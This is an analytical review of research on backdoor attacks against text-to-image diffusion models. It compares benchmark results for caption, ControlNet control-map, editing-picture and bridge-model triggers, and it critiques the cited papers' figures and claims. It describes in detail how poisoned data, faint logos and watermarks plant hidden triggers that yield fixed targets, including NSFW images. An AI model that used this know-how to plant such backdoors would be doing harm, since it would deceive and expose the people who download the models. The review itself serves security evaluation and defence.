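The table gives GPT-4o's scores for the object attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Textual inversion and DreamBooth are the two versions of the personalisation attack.

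| Attack | What the attacker changes | Success | Preservation | Clean captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, whole caption | Text encoder | 96.8% | 5.50% | 83.41% |
| Textual inversion | Embedding of a new token | 88.7% | 30.34% | 84.27% |
| EvilEdit | Cross-attention matrices | 61.1% | 85.25% | 83.01% |
| DreamBooth | Denoiser | 51.3% | 60.22% | 70.87% |
| BadT2I | Denoiser | 40.3% | 82.19% | 83.94% |

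The two attacks that produce a cat most reliably lose most of the caption. EvilEdit and BadT2I keep more than 80% of the rest but produce a cat less often. EvilEdit does better than BadT2I on both measures, and it took Lin and colleagues about 17 seconds with no training data. (The title of the EvilEdit paper gives the time as one second.)

Part of this pattern could arise because unsuccessful attacks leave the picture alone. BadT2I failed to produce a cat in 59.7% of its images, and those images may have raised its average preservation rate. Simple arithmetic limits how much this can matter, if the preservation rate is an average over all triggered images. Suppose that EvilEdit's 38.9% of unsuccessful images preserved everything. The successful ones must then have preserved an average of

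(85.25 − 38.9)/0.611 ≈ 76%

and if the unsuccessful images preserved less, the successful ones preserved more. The same calculation gives at least 56% for BadT2I. For textual inversion, assume instead that the unsuccessful images preserved nothing. The successful ones then preserved at most 30.34/0.887, or about 34%. EvilEdit's cats therefore really do come with much more of the requested scene than textual inversion's.

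Rickrolling's rate was only 5.50% because its target in the benchmark was the whole caption "A photo of a cat". That caption mentions no beach or umbrella, so the attack discards the scene by design. The low rate is weak evidence about text encoders in general, since the attribute version of Rickrolling is meant to keep the scene.

With textual inversion, the disappearance of the scene is unintended. One possible cause is that the text encoder mixes information between tokens, so an unusual new embedding can alter the vectors of the words around it. Huang and colleagues' method also trains the embedding to reproduce a few pictures of one object and doesn't reward it for fitting into a longer caption.

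DreamBooth scores lowest on clean captions, about 12 points below the next lowest, which agrees with the damage Huang and colleagues found.

### Patches and styles

A patch or a style can be added to a picture of a dog without removing the dog. The results for these targets, also on Stable Diffusion 1.5, include Pan and colleagues' data-only attack, which Lin and colleagues call BiBadDiff.

| Attack | Target | Success | Preservation | Clean captions |
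|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | Patch | 99.6% | 89.69% | 84.51% |
| Data-only poisoning | Patch | 34.1% | 25.72% | 19.48% |
| Rickrolling, attribute | Style | 96.3% | 65.92% | 86.18% |
| BadT2I | Style | 91.3% | 90.68% | 84.82% |

BadT2I gives the clearest comparison because it has results for three kinds of target. Its success rate is 99.6% for the patch and 91.3% for the style, but only 40.3% for the cat. The cat is probably harder because the triggered caption still contains the word "dog", and the trigger has to override what the denoiser has learned from many pictures about that word. A patch in the corner doesn't conflict with the caption, and neither does a style when the caption doesn't mention one.

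The evidence supports this explanation better for patches than for styles. In Zhai and colleagues' own tests of BadT2I, patches also worked best, but styles did no better than object swaps. Their classifiers may have been stricter about style than GPT-4o was, or the benchmark's style may have been easier to learn.

Rickrolling succeeds 96–97% of the time whether the target is a style or a whole caption, but preservation is 65.92% for a style and 5.50% for a whole caption. An attacker who controls the encoder doesn't have to overcome the effect of the word "dog", because the denoiser never receives that word's usual vector.

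The weak result for data-only poisoning is a poor measure of what altered data can do. The model scored only 19.48% on clean captions, so it had lost much of its ability to follow captions, and a damaged model will also do badly on triggered ones. The test is also poorly suited to this attack, because Pan and colleagues' version has no secret trigger to separate poisoned requests from clean ones.

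When Pan and colleagues used the same share of poisoned data for their attack and BadT2I, the gap was only 12 to 14 points. The attacker's lack of control over the training program therefore can't by itself explain the benchmark's 65-point gap.

### Fixed images from noise and captions

When the target is one fixed image, the attacker wants to discard the user's entire request, so Lin and colleagues don't calculate a preservation rate. They measure the mean squared error between the generated picture and the target, which is 0 for a perfect copy, and use FID to assess the model's behaviour without a trigger. Four of the attacks put the trigger in the starting noise: BadDiffusion, TrojDiff, VillanDiffusion and InviBackdoor, which makes the noise trigger harder to see. The caption version of VillanDiffusion also produces a fixed image.

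An average error can't be converted into a success rate. Suppose one attack copies the target perfectly 95 times out of 100 and has an error of 1 the other five times. Its average error is 0.05, the same as for an attack whose pictures all have an error of 0.05. Someone who needed a recognisable copy every time would prefer the second attack.

The noise attacks run on a small unconditional model and the caption attack runs on Stable Diffusion, so the model, the training pictures and the position of the trigger all differ. A lower error for a caption trigger than for a noise trigger therefore wouldn't prove that captions are easier to attack. To isolate the effect of the trigger's position, someone would have to plant both triggers in the same conditional model, with the same target and amount of training.

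### Other models and later tests

The released models include versions based on Stable Diffusion 2.0, with scores listed in the benchmark's model card, which is copied on the website AlphaNeural. For the object attacks, Rickrolling succeeded 83.7% of the time on this model and EvilEdit 52.6%, while BadT2I fell to 8.3% and DreamBooth to 4.4%. BadT2I's preservation rate rose to 91.96%, as expected if the trigger usually did nothing. The style attacks remained much more effective, at 95.5% for Rickrolling and 89.8% for BadT2I.

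Some of the Stable Diffusion 2.0 figures may be copying errors. BadT2I's patch attack and textual inversion have the same success rate (67.7%) and preservation rate (67.09%), although they are different attacks with different targets. EvilEdit has 76.60% for both preservation and clean captions. The large drops for BadT2I and DreamBooth could mean that the newer model is harder to attack, or only that training settings suited to version 1.5 don't suit version 2.0.

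Results also differ between studies that use the same base model. In 2026, SemBD and MELT each reran EvilEdit on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and reported a 100% success rate, while BackdoorDM reported only 61.1%. All three reported rates of 97–99% for Rickrolling, so EvilEdit's ranking is much less certain than Rickrolling's. The choice of trigger and target may matter more for EvilEdit because it edits the matrices for a particular pair of vectors. The judges may also have used different criteria for success.

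*BackdoorDM* relies heavily on GPT-4o to judge the attacks. GPT-4o may recognise a cat more reliably than a style, which would distort comparisons between targets. If it made the same mistakes about every attack, the ranking would still hold even if the percentages were wrong. *PEPPER* (2025), which proposes a defence, measures the success of VillanDiffusion, Rickrolling, textual inversion and EvilEdit with both CLIP and GPT-4o, and tests short and long prompts separately. Long prompts are useful because they contain more details that an attack can lose.

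*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) covers newer models and attacks. Its experiments extend to SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and include BadT2I, EvilEdit, Rickrolling and two attacks from 2026, MasqLoRA and STEBA. Each attack is tested with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts. However, the experiments measure how well a defender can detect a trigger, so they don't rank the attacks by how well they reach their targets.

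The attacks share a base model and a judge but use different resources. EvilEdit uses no training data, while the attacks that train a denoiser need pictures and much more computation, in varying amounts. A low success rate could therefore reflect too little training or a weak method. None of the nine attacks puts a trigger in a ControlNet's control map or in a picture to be edited, though users often supply these inputs.

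## ControlNet: a trigger in the edge map or pose

Users often extract control maps from other people's photographs, so a map can carry a trigger that neither the user nor the caption mentions. Lapid and Dubin (2025) planted a backdoor in a ControlNet, using a small logo on a photograph as the trigger. When a user extracts an edge map from the photograph and gives it to the altered ControlNet, the model produces a fixed not-safe-for-work (NSFW) picture instead of what the caption describes, even if the caption contains no trigger.

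### From the photograph to the map

A ControlNet normally trains on photographs, each paired with a caption and its edge map. To make the poisoned examples, Lapid and Dubin added the logo to the photograph, extracted the edge map again, and paired the new map with the target. They did not change the training loss.

If the logo's outline appears only in maps paired with the target, the probability of the target given that outline is 1, as with a made-up word in a caption. This link may be harder to learn than one with a word, though, because a made-up word is the same token every time, while the outline is a small part of a map that otherwise differs in every example.

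The ControlNet receives the edge map but not the photograph, so the logo can act as a trigger only if it changes the map. Otherwise, the ControlNet gets the same input with or without the logo and can't respond differently. Edge detectors keep the places where brightness changes abruptly and discard most of the photograph, including its colours and gradual shading.

As an illustration, suppose the logo has a brightness of 200 and lies on a plain area with a brightness of 100. Blending it at a strength s between 0 and 1 gives a brightness of 100 + 100s, so the jump at the logo's border is 100s. If the detector draws a line wherever the jump exceeds 5, a strength of 0.1 is enough, since it gives a jump of 10. If the threshold is 30, the strength must exceed 0.3. A simple edge map has only black and white pixels, so any line the faint logo leaves is as bright as one from a fully opaque logo.

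An attacker can use a faint logo because its outline can show clearly in the edge map even when the logo is hard to see in the photograph. In Lapid and Dubin's examples, the pattern remained clear in the edge map at a strength of 0.1. They describe the logo as almost imperceptible in the photograph up to a strength of 0.3 and increasingly visible above about 0.5. Someone who checked only the photograph could therefore miss a logo that would be easier to spot in the map.

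Because the base model stays frozen, only the ControlNet's weights could reveal the backdoor. These weights begin as a copy of part of the U-Net, but benign training also changes them, so a difference from the original isn't suspicious. If an unknown author publishes a ControlNet, there may be no trustworthy version to compare it with.

### How often the trigger worked

Lapid and Dubin trained ControlNets for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2 on pictures from ImageNet and on celebrity portraits from CelebA-HQ. They tested each with 100 images. The table gives the attack success rates at three poisoning rates.

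| Training pictures | Base model | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA-HQ | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| CelebA-HQ | Stable Diffusion 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |

With 1% of the data poisoned, the success rate was 90–98% in three of the four settings and 64% for portraits with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The abstract reports only the 90–98% range. It also states that poisoning 5% strengthens the backdoor further, which was true in three settings, but for portraits with Stable Diffusion 2 the success rate fell from 98% to 74%.

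With 100 test images, a measured rate of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about 83–94%, so the difference between 90% and 91% is well within sampling error. The fall from 98% to 74% is too large to be explained by the choice of test images, since the intervals are about 93–99% and 65–82%. The fall from 100% to 89% on ImageNet is also unlikely to be due to sampling error.

The pattern in the table is more likely to come from randomness in training than from the added poisoned examples, which shouldn't make the link harder to learn. Two ControlNets trained on the same data can learn the link to different degrees. The confidence intervals don't include this variation, because they describe repeated tests of one trained ControlNet. Training several ControlNets at each poisoning rate, with different random seeds, would show how much of the pattern is noise.

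Even the lowest figure, 64%, would be serious for a user. But the table doesn't show that poisoning 1% of the examples is enough in general. That share would be 500 poisoned pairs for a ControlNet trained on 50,000 examples, but only 10 for one trained on 1,000. The results of *Silent Branding Attack* suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters as well as their share.

### Trigger strength, ControlNet weight and steps

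Lapid and Dubin also varied three settings at generation time and measured the average score from an NSFW classifier, which runs from 0 to 1. This average isn't directly comparable with the success rates above, because 0.65 could mean that 65% of the pictures were clearly NSFW and the rest harmless, or that every picture scored about 0.65. The classifier also doesn't measure whether a picture is an exact copy of the target.

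As the logo became stronger, the score rose quickly to its maximum on ImageNet with both base models and on portraits with Stable Diffusion 1.5. This fits how an edge detector works, because it draws a full line as soon as the logo is strong enough. For portraits with Stable Diffusion 2, the score levelled off at about 0.7. This setting also had the 74% success rate, so the ControlNet had probably learned the link only partly, and making the logo more visible couldn't raise the score further.

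The ControlNet weight had a larger effect. It multiplies what the ControlNet adds to the frozen model's features, so the trigger can't work at a weight of 0, and at 1 the ControlNet has the same influence as during training. In all four settings, the score stayed near zero at weights below 0.4. Above 0.5, the attack almost always succeeded on ImageNet and on portraits with Stable Diffusion 1.5. On portraits with Stable Diffusion 2, the score rose more slowly and reached only about 0.65 at full weight.

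The ControlNet's output enters in the middle of the U-Net, and later layers process it nonlinearly, so raising its weight can produce a sharp change like this. If the weight simply mixed two finished pictures, the target would become gradually clearer instead. Generation also feeds each result into the next step. A push towards the target that is strong enough to change the early steps leaves a noisy image that already resembles the target, which makes the later steps more likely to continue towards it. The classifier may sharpen the change further, since a faint trace of an NSFW picture might not raise its score.

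Lowering the weight to 0.3 would have avoided the target in these tests, but it would also have weakened the ControlNet's ordinary control over the picture. The threshold of 0.4 isn't a safe limit for other ControlNets, because it depends on the size of each ControlNet's output.

The number of denoising steps hardly affected the score. Lapid and Dubin tried 10 to 100 steps, and the score stayed above 0.9 on ImageNet and at about 0.95 to 1 for portraits with Stable Diffusion 1.5. For portraits with Stable Diffusion 2, it moved between 0.5 and 0.7 without a clear trend. If the marked map always leads to one fixed picture, the estimate of the clean image is the same at every step, so the number of steps makes little difference.

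### Guidance and a marked map

The ControlNet weight is separate from the guidance scale w, and guidance treats a trigger in a control map differently from one in a caption. At each step, a score implies an estimate of the clean picture. Write e_c for the estimate from the run with the caption and e_∅ for the one from the run without it. Because the estimate depends linearly on the score, guidance combines the two estimates in the same way as the scores:

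e_∅ + w(e_c − e_∅)

Suppose the software adds the ControlNet's output to both runs, and the ControlNet has learned to produce the target y from a marked map regardless of the caption. Both estimates are then y, and the guided estimate is y + w(y − y) = y, so the trigger works at any guidance scale w.

If the software adds the ControlNet's output only to the run with the caption, the other run has its own estimate, m, and the guided estimate is m + w(y − m). With m = 0, y = 2 and w = 7.5, this is 15, far beyond the target. Later steps may correct some of the overshoot, because once the noisy image looks like y, the run without the caption will also predict something close to y. A caption trigger always works this way, since the caption never enters the unconditional run. In this idealised case, an attacker can therefore influence both runs with a control map but not with a caption.

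### Clean behaviour

Lapid and Dubin conclude that images from unmarked maps are "visually and numerically indistinguishable from those of an unpoisoned model". They base this on CLIP scores, LPIPS and two older measures, SSIM and PSNR. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images region by region, and PSNR is based on their average squared pixel difference.

SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS all compare a picture with a reference picture, so what the scores mean depends on the reference. The original photograph is a poor reference by itself, because an edge map fixes the outlines but leaves colour, texture and lighting open, and even an unpoisoned ControlNet would produce a picture that differs from the photograph. To support the conclusion, the scores have to be compared with those of an unpoisoned ControlNet with the same training pictures, base model and starting noise. Two unpoisoned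 ControlNets would also differ slightly from each other, and that difference is the natural baseline for judging the poisoned one.

Average scores could also miss faults on inputs that resemble the trigger, as Chen and Zhu found for the text encoder. Photographs often contain badges, labels and other logos, whose outlines may resemble those of the attacker's logo. Testing on such photographs would show how often the backdoor activates by accident. Users would notice an unexpected NSFW picture much more easily than a slightly wrong colour or style, so even a low rate of accidental activation could lead them to discover the backdoor.

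### Who plants the backdoor

Lapid and Dubin describe the attacker in two ways. In one, the attacker slips a few poisoned examples into data that someone else uses to train a ControlNet. In the other, the attacker trains the ControlNet and uploads it for others to download. The low poisoning rate matters only in the first case, because someone who trains the ControlNet can poison half the data and also change the loss.

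An attacker who contributes only data must get it past whoever assembles the training set. The poisoned examples here all pair the same NSFW picture with an edge map of something else, so a filter for NSFW content or a search for duplicates would probably find them, even though the logo is faint. A less conspicuous target, such as a harmless-looking product, would be harder to filter out, but the experiments don't include one.

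People often download ControlNets separately from the base model, so an attacker can upload a finished one without revealing its training data. To activate the backdoor, the attacker must still get marked photographs to people who use that ControlNet or enter a marked map directly, for instance on a website that runs the ControlNet for visitors.

Lapid and Dubin both work for a security company, which has a commercial interest in such threats. That doesn't discredit their measurements, but it is a reason to read the table as well as the abstract. They call a compromised ControlNet "an undetectable threat", which goes further than their tests. Scores on ordinary maps are similar with and without the backdoor, so they won't reveal it, but a test that looks for it directly might.

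### Combining the map with the caption

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) had already attacked the conditioning pathway when Lapid and Dubin described it as an underexplored target. The first version of their paper, *Control ControlNet*, appeared in July 2024, a year before Lapid and Dubin's. Their attack combines triggers in the control map and the caption, with an optional third trigger in the picture for image-to-image tasks.

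Pan, Dai and colleagues put the trigger into the control map rather than into a photograph from which the user extracts the map. The trigger therefore doesn't have to survive extraction, but the attacker has to control the map. They poisoned 5% of the training data and altered the text encoder. They tested each attack with 1,000 triggered inputs and evaluated the results with a classifier.

| Pictures | Control map | Words in the caption | Target | Success, combined triggers | Success, one trigger alone | Rise in FID |
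|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel art | Edges | "pixlated image" | A patch with a cartoon bee | 97.6% | 76.1% and 64.2% | 47% |
| Cat faces | Depth | "kitty" | A dog | 96.9% | 16.2% and 15.5% | 5% |
| MS-COCO photographs | Mask | "picture" | A hat | 99.1% | Not reported | 25% |

The two single-trigger figures come from testing the caption and the control map separately. The drop is very large for cats and moderate for the bee.

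Requiring two triggers has an advantage for an attacker who wants to use ordinary words. "Picture" would be a poor trigger by itself, because many clean captions contain it and those pairs would lower the target's share. But the pairs that contain both the word and the marked map are all poisoned. A perfectly fitted model would give

p(target | word and mark) = 1

p(target | word without mark) = 0

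so ordinary users of the word would see nothing wrong. The trained models only partly learned this distinction. With "kitty" and an unmarked map, the attack still succeeded about 16% of the time, so roughly one in six people asking for a kitty would get a dog. For the bee, either trigger alone worked more often than not.

The 16% figure also raises the question of how fully the text encoder had changed. Pan, Dai and colleagues meant it to give "kitty" the meaning of "dog" while keeping the meaning of "cat". If it did so fully, the caption alone should often have produced dogs. Perhaps it didn't because the unmarked depth map had the shape of a cat's face, which kept the picture a cat, or because the encoder had changed only slightly.

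Their account of the encoder's training makes this harder to settle. They present their method as the first of its kind, but its two losses, one for the trigger and one for clean behaviour, serve the same purposes as those in *Rickrolling the Artist*. They compare two vectors with a formula printed as −1 divided by the cosine similarity. This equals −1 when the vectors point the same way and −2 when their similarity is 0.5, so minimising it would push similar vectors apart. Either the formula is a misprint or the training did not do what they intended.

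The paper describes the attack as preserving the model's performance, but image quality on clean inputs worsened, with FID rising by 47% on pixel art and 25% on MS-COCO. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, BadT2I's backdoors raised FID by less than 4%. The comparison is loose because the datasets differ, but a user who measured image quality might notice a 47% rise.

Lapid and Dubin's results are the stronger evidence that a control map can carry a trigger alone. At 5% poisoning, their attack succeeded 74–100% of the time without any trigger in the caption, while a single trigger in the earlier attack by Pan, Dai and colleagues succeeded at most 76% of the time. The lower rates don't contradict Lapid and Dubin's, because Pan, Dai and colleagues trained their model on triggers in combination, which did little to make it respond to one alone.

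### Pose maps and other extractors

Lapid and Dubin revised their paper for an AAAI 2026 workshop and extended the experiments to SDXL and pose maps. Pose maps are a different problem for an attacker who can alter only a photograph, because the extraction program finds a person's joints and draws them as a stick figure. A logo on the person's shirt normally leaves the joints where they were, so the map doesn't change and the ControlNet receives no trigger.

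A trigger for a pose ControlNet therefore has to be a mark in the finished map or an unusual arrangement of the joints. Such a mark could reach someone who downloads ready-made poses, but not someone who extracts a pose from a photograph. An unusual pose could survive extraction, but it would constrain the photograph much more than a small logo does. An innocent user might also choose that pose by chance and activate the backdoor.

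Depth maps are closer to pose maps than to edge maps in this respect. A logo printed on a wall is at the same distance from the camera as the wall, so an accurate depth map wouldn't contain it. Some printed patterns may confuse the program that extracts the depth map, but an attacker can't rely on a flat logo as they can with edge maps. The same photograph can therefore carry a trigger to one ControlNet but not to another.

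### Training the backdoor away

The revised paper also proposes clean fine-tuning as a repair. The user keeps the base model frozen and continues training the ControlNet at a lower learning rate on pairs known to be clean. Lapid and Dubin report that this reduces the attack success rate on held-out data and call it a practical defence.

This is more encouraging than the results for captions, where the BadT2I and SemBD backdoors both survived further training on clean pairs. Those pairs did not directly show the model what the trigger should produce. Clean edge maps may come closer, because they contain many small outlines, some of which resemble parts of a logo, and each map is paired with an ordinary picture. Training on them could weaken the ControlNet's response to the trigger even if the exact logo never appears. Ordinary captions contain nothing similar to an invisible character used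 as a trigger. This explanation is untested, and it would apply less to pose maps, where an added mark looks like nothing else in the data.

Clean fine-tuning also requires image-map pairs that the attacker hasn't touched and enough computing power to train the ControlNet. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether the repair has worked, so training a new ControlNet from scratch on the same pairs may be safer for them, if they have enough pairs.

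## Image editing: a trigger in the picture to be edited

An editing model takes a picture and an instruction, such as "make it snow", and returns an edited version. Users write the instruction themselves but often edit pictures that someone else made. A user who types an ordinary instruction can therefore still give the model a trigger by editing a downloaded picture.

A picture also has far more room for a hidden pattern than a caption does. At 256 × 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, it contains 196,608 numbers from 0 to 255, and few people would notice if many of them changed by one or two. An edge detector would usually discard such a faint pattern before it reached a ControlNet. Editing models such as InstructPix2Pix, released in 2023, use no edge detector. They compress the picture into a latent and give it to the denoiser at every step, so any pattern that changes the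 latent can act as a trigger.

The training pairs work the same way as they do for captions. If every marked picture is paired with the same target y, the score for a marked picture points toward y whatever the instruction. In practice, the attack depends on the network learning to detect the mark and people failing to notice it.

### A patch on the picture or a word in the instruction

In *TrojanEdit*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared triggers in the picture and in the instruction on four editing models, including InstructPix2Pix. Their own attack combines a 16 × 16 pixel white patch on the picture with an exclamation mark in the instruction. They also adapted earlier attacks that use only one input. They altered 4% of the training data. The target was one fixed image, and they trained a classifier to recognise it.

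The table gives averages over the four models for some of these attacks. Accidental activation is the share of inputs without a trigger that still produced the target. The last column uses CLIP to compare pictures without a trigger with their edited versions.

| Attack | Place of the trigger | Success | Accidental activation | Similarity to the original, clean edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Picture | 71.75% | 2.00% | 82.65% |
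| VillanDiffusion | Instruction | 90.00% | 5.00% | 70.25% |
| Personalisation | Instruction | 89.75% | 19.50% | 74.25% |
| BadT2I | Instruction | 30.75% | 27.50% | 75.00% |
| TrojanEdit | Both | 97.75% | 0.25% | 81.25% |

The attacks through the instruction succeeded more often than those through the picture, except for BadT2I. BadT2I's target appeared nearly as often without the trigger as with it.

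Guo and colleagues conclude that instruction triggers do more damage to ordinary editing. The similarity scores only weakly support this, because an editor that ignored the instruction and returned the picture unchanged would score 100%. The comparison also does not include an untampered editor. For a second target, a black-and-white style, the similarity scores of two attacks exactly match their success rates on all four models, which suggests a copying error.

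TrojanEdit is meant to activate only when both triggers are present. Ordinary training on marked pairs didn't achieve this on InstructPix2Pix, so Guo and colleagues rescaled the training signals from the two inputs.

| Trigger present | Success, ordinary training | Success, rescaled training |
|---|---|---|
| Patch only | 0% | 0% |
| Exclamation mark only | 96.45% | 0% |
| Both | 96.35% | 98.83% |

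BadDiffusion, which used only a patch as its trigger, succeeded 75% of the time on the same model, so the network could learn a patch. When trained with both triggers, it learned only the exclamation mark. This is because every poisoned pair contained both triggers and every clean pair contained neither. Either trigger alone was enough to predict the target, and no example contained just one, so the network could rely on whichever was easier to learn.

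Guo and colleagues attribute the effect to the instruction's larger gradients, the signals that change the network's parameters during training. Their abstract says the picture is usually the dominant input, but their results show the opposite. They prove only that the picture's total update is smaller than the instruction's by a constant factor. From this they conclude that it shrinks to zero relative to the instruction's, which doesn't follow.

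Their remedy is also hard to reconcile with its result. As printed, the rescaling swaps the sizes of the two gradients instead of making them equal. The printed procedure trains the model to produce the target from each trigger alone, so single triggers should work, yet the measured rate for both is 0%. The actual training may have differed from the description. The results for single-input attacks don't depend on this procedure.

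### Faint patterns in an inpainting model

A white patch is a poor trigger for a picture that strangers will download, because they can see it and crop it out. Li, Ma and Cheng (2024) tried fainter patterns in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, a few months before TrojanEdit. They attacked an inpainting model, which takes a picture with a hole, a mask that marks the hole, and a caption.

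A small network generates a different trigger pattern for each picture. Li and colleagues limit how much the pattern can change any pixel and allow no change inside the hole, where every value should be zero and any other value would reveal the trigger. They alternate between training this network and training the inpainting model. The pattern network learns to make the current inpainting model produce the target, and the inpainting model learns to respond to the current patterns while still filling holes normally in unmarked pictures.

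For the inpainting model, the loss on a marked picture is

‖ε − ε_θ(y_t, t, x̃ + δ, M, c)‖²

where y_t is the noisy target, x̃ the picture with the hole, δ the pattern, M the mask and c the caption. This is ordinary noise prediction with the wrong picture as the answer. The attacker nevertheless needs control of the training program, because the patterns change as the model learns.

Li and colleagues want the model to make the same prediction with and without the caption whenever the pattern is present. The target then appears at any guidance scale, as it does when both guidance runs use a marked control map.

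They tested the attack on MS-COCO pictures of only 64 × 64 pixels, changing each pixel value by at most 0.04. If the values run from −1 to 1, as is common in diffusion models, this is 2% of the range, or about 5 levels out of 255. On unmarked pictures, the backdoor barely changed the scores: FID was 1.01, compared with 1.00 for the clean model, and LPIPS was 0.064 for both. Scores this good are to be expected when most of each picture is already given.

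Li and colleagues report an average squared error of 0.00685 between the triggered outputs and the target, but no success rate. Another of their tests allows a rough estimate, because it includes a model without the backdoor, whose outputs had an average error of 0.452. If every failed attack also had an error of 0.452 and every successful one copied the target perfectly, the failure rate would be 0.00685/0.452, or 1.5%. The backdoored model's average error was higher in that other test, at 0.026, which gives a failure rate of about 6%. On these assumptions, the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time.

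The backdoor was tested as a way to check who owns a model. A developer can plant such a backdoor in their own model, then send marked pictures to a suspected copy. If the copy returns the target, it probably derives from the developer's model. Fifty pictures were enough to show the large gap between the two average errors.

This use suits the method better than an attack through downloaded files does. The pattern network needs the mask to compute the pattern, but a user normally draws the mask after downloading the picture, so someone who posts a marked picture online can't know which part the user will remove. The experiments don't show whether a pattern made for one mask works with another.

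### A watermark as the trigger

A watermarking network can hide a message in a whole picture, whatever edit is made later. In *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) used three existing watermarking networks, each hiding the same 100-bit message. They trained InstructPix2Pix to return one fixed image for watermarked pictures and to follow the editing instruction for all others. They argue that people can still perceive earlier triggers meant to be invisible, including those of Li and colleagues.

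The test used 1,000 pictures, with 10% of the training data poisoned, and counted an output as the target if its average squared error was below 0.1. A higher PSNR means the watermarked picture is closer to the original.

| Watermark | Success | Accidental activation | PSNR of the watermarked picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | 95.6% | 0.0% | 31.9 |
| RoSteALS | 89.4% | 0.3% | 28.4 |
| VINE | 55.2% | 11.4% | 37.9 |

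These PSNR values correspond to typical pixel changes of about 6 levels out of 255 for StegaStamp, 10 for RoSteALS and 3 for VINE. VINE altered the pictures least and was the least effective trigger, although its developers designed it to survive image editing. RoSteALS changed the pixels more than StegaStamp but succeeded less often, so the size of the change doesn't fully explain the ranking.

Chen, Huang and colleagues suggest that the change in the latent matters instead. Of the three watermarks, StegaStamp changed the latent most. Their explanation makes sense because the denoiser receives only the latent, but three watermarks are too few to establish a rule. The results do show that the attacker's difficulty is finding a pattern that the autoencoder preserves and people can't see.

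Without the trigger, the backdoored models still followed editing instructions but preserved somewhat less of the original picture. The CLIP similarity between original and edited pictures fell from 0.822 in the untampered model to 0.759 with StegaStamp and 0.745 with RoSteALS. Another score, which measures whether the change in the picture matches the change in the text, stayed almost the same.

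The main results rely on a changed loss as well as poisoned data, although the abstract presents the attack as data poisoning. The changed loss compares the decoded picture with the intended one. With the ordinary noise-prediction loss alone, StegaStamp's success rate fell to 62.4%, with 11.2% accidental activation. RoSteALS's success rate was 34.2%, barely above its 30.1% accidental activation. An attacker who could only contribute data would therefore have a much less reliable backdoor.

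A downloaded picture has often passed through several programs, so the watermark also has to survive changes to the file. Chen, Huang and colleagues altered watermarked pictures using changes from WAVES, a standard test for watermarks, and measured how often the target still appeared.

| Change to the watermarked picture | StegaStamp | RoSteALS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 89.4% |
| Part of the picture erased | 92.6% | 90.6% |
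| JPEG compression | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| Added noise | 81.6% | 61.8% |
| Brightness | 77.7% | 75.5% |
| Contrast | 68.1% | 75.6% |
| Blur | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| Cropping and resizing | 19.7% | 3.2% |
| Rotation | 1.9% | 0.6% |

JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploaded pictures, left both triggers largely intact, but cropping and rotation nearly always disabled them. InstructPix2Pix keeps each part of the picture at its position on the grid, so the network may have learned the pattern only in the watermark's usual position. A user who crops a photograph before editing it could therefore disable the trigger by accident.

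Compression also made some pictures without a watermark produce the target, which could expose the backdoor. In the StegaStamp model, 8.3% of these pictures did so after compression, compared with none before.

Chen, Huang and colleagues propose the method partly to protect people who share pictures and don't want others to edit them. The watermark would make an editing model return the fixed image. This works only if the model has the matching backdoor, and someone determined to edit the picture could get around it by rotating the picture slightly or using another model.

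InstructPix2Pix is also older than editors such as Qwen-Image-2.0. Qwen-Image-2.0 still gives the denoiser a latent of the picture, so a similar trigger is plausible there, but a different autoencoder might preserve a given watermark better or worse.

### When the picture is the starting point

All these editors begin from random noise and use the picture as a condition. A bridge model begins from the picture itself. In the version that Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MixBridge*, attacked, x_1 is the input picture and x_0 is the desired output. During training, the network receives a noisy mixture of the two, with the average

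(1 − a)·x_0 + a·x_1

where a is 1 at the start of generation and falls to 0 at the end. The noise disappears at both ends. To sharpen a photograph, for example, the model starts from the blurred version and moves step by step to a sharp one.

The input picture therefore serves as both the starting noise and the condition. An attacker who controls only the training data can't plant a trigger in random starting noise, but a bridge model starts from a picture in the training set, so the attacker can put a patch on that picture and pair it with the target. Qin and colleagues prove that the path between the two always has the patched picture and the target as its endpoints, so the attacker can leave the differential equation unchanged. *GoodDiffusion* (2026), which proposes copyright protection for bridge models, also describes the attack as training on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss on clean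 pairs and on poisoned pairs.

Qin and colleagues tested this on a model that enlarges small portraits. When they trained one network on equal numbers of clean pairs and pairs whose target was another person's face, the backdoor succeeded 98.3% of the time. But FID on clean portraits rose from 72.6 to 132.8, a loss of quality that a user would probably notice. With three backdoors, each with its own patch and target, the average success rate fell to 60.9% and FID rose to 161.4.

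One likely reason is that the patch fades. InstructPix2Pix receives the marked picture unchanged at every step, whereas this bridge network receives only the current mixture. If a patch is 100 levels brighter than its surroundings, it contributes 100 levels at the start but only 20 when a has fallen to 0.2. From then on, the network has to rely more on the partly formed output to determine which picture to produce.

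Qin and colleagues explain the damage with a theorem. When one network learns several tasks, its best score is a weighted average of the scores for each task, which corresponds to a geometric mean of their distributions. Images drawn from that mean may resemble none of the intended pictures. But the weights depend on how clearly the input identifies the task, so an obvious patch should limit the mixing. On a second problem, filling holes in ImageNet pictures, a single network with all three backdoors still succeeded 89.9% of the time on average, although FID rose from 14.1 to 29.6.

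MixBridge avoids the conflict by training a separate network for each task and combining their outputs. Another network sets the weight of each output based on the input. With three backdoors in the portrait model, the average success rate was 96.5% and FID was 71.8, about the same as for the clean model. The combined model has four image networks instead of one, so some of the improvement may come from its size.

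In a smaller version with one backdoor, poisoning 10% of the data was enough for a 98.3% success rate. But to use MixBridge, an attacker has to design and train the whole model. The data-only attack on a single network also worked, but it degraded clean behaviour much more.

### Pictures from strangers

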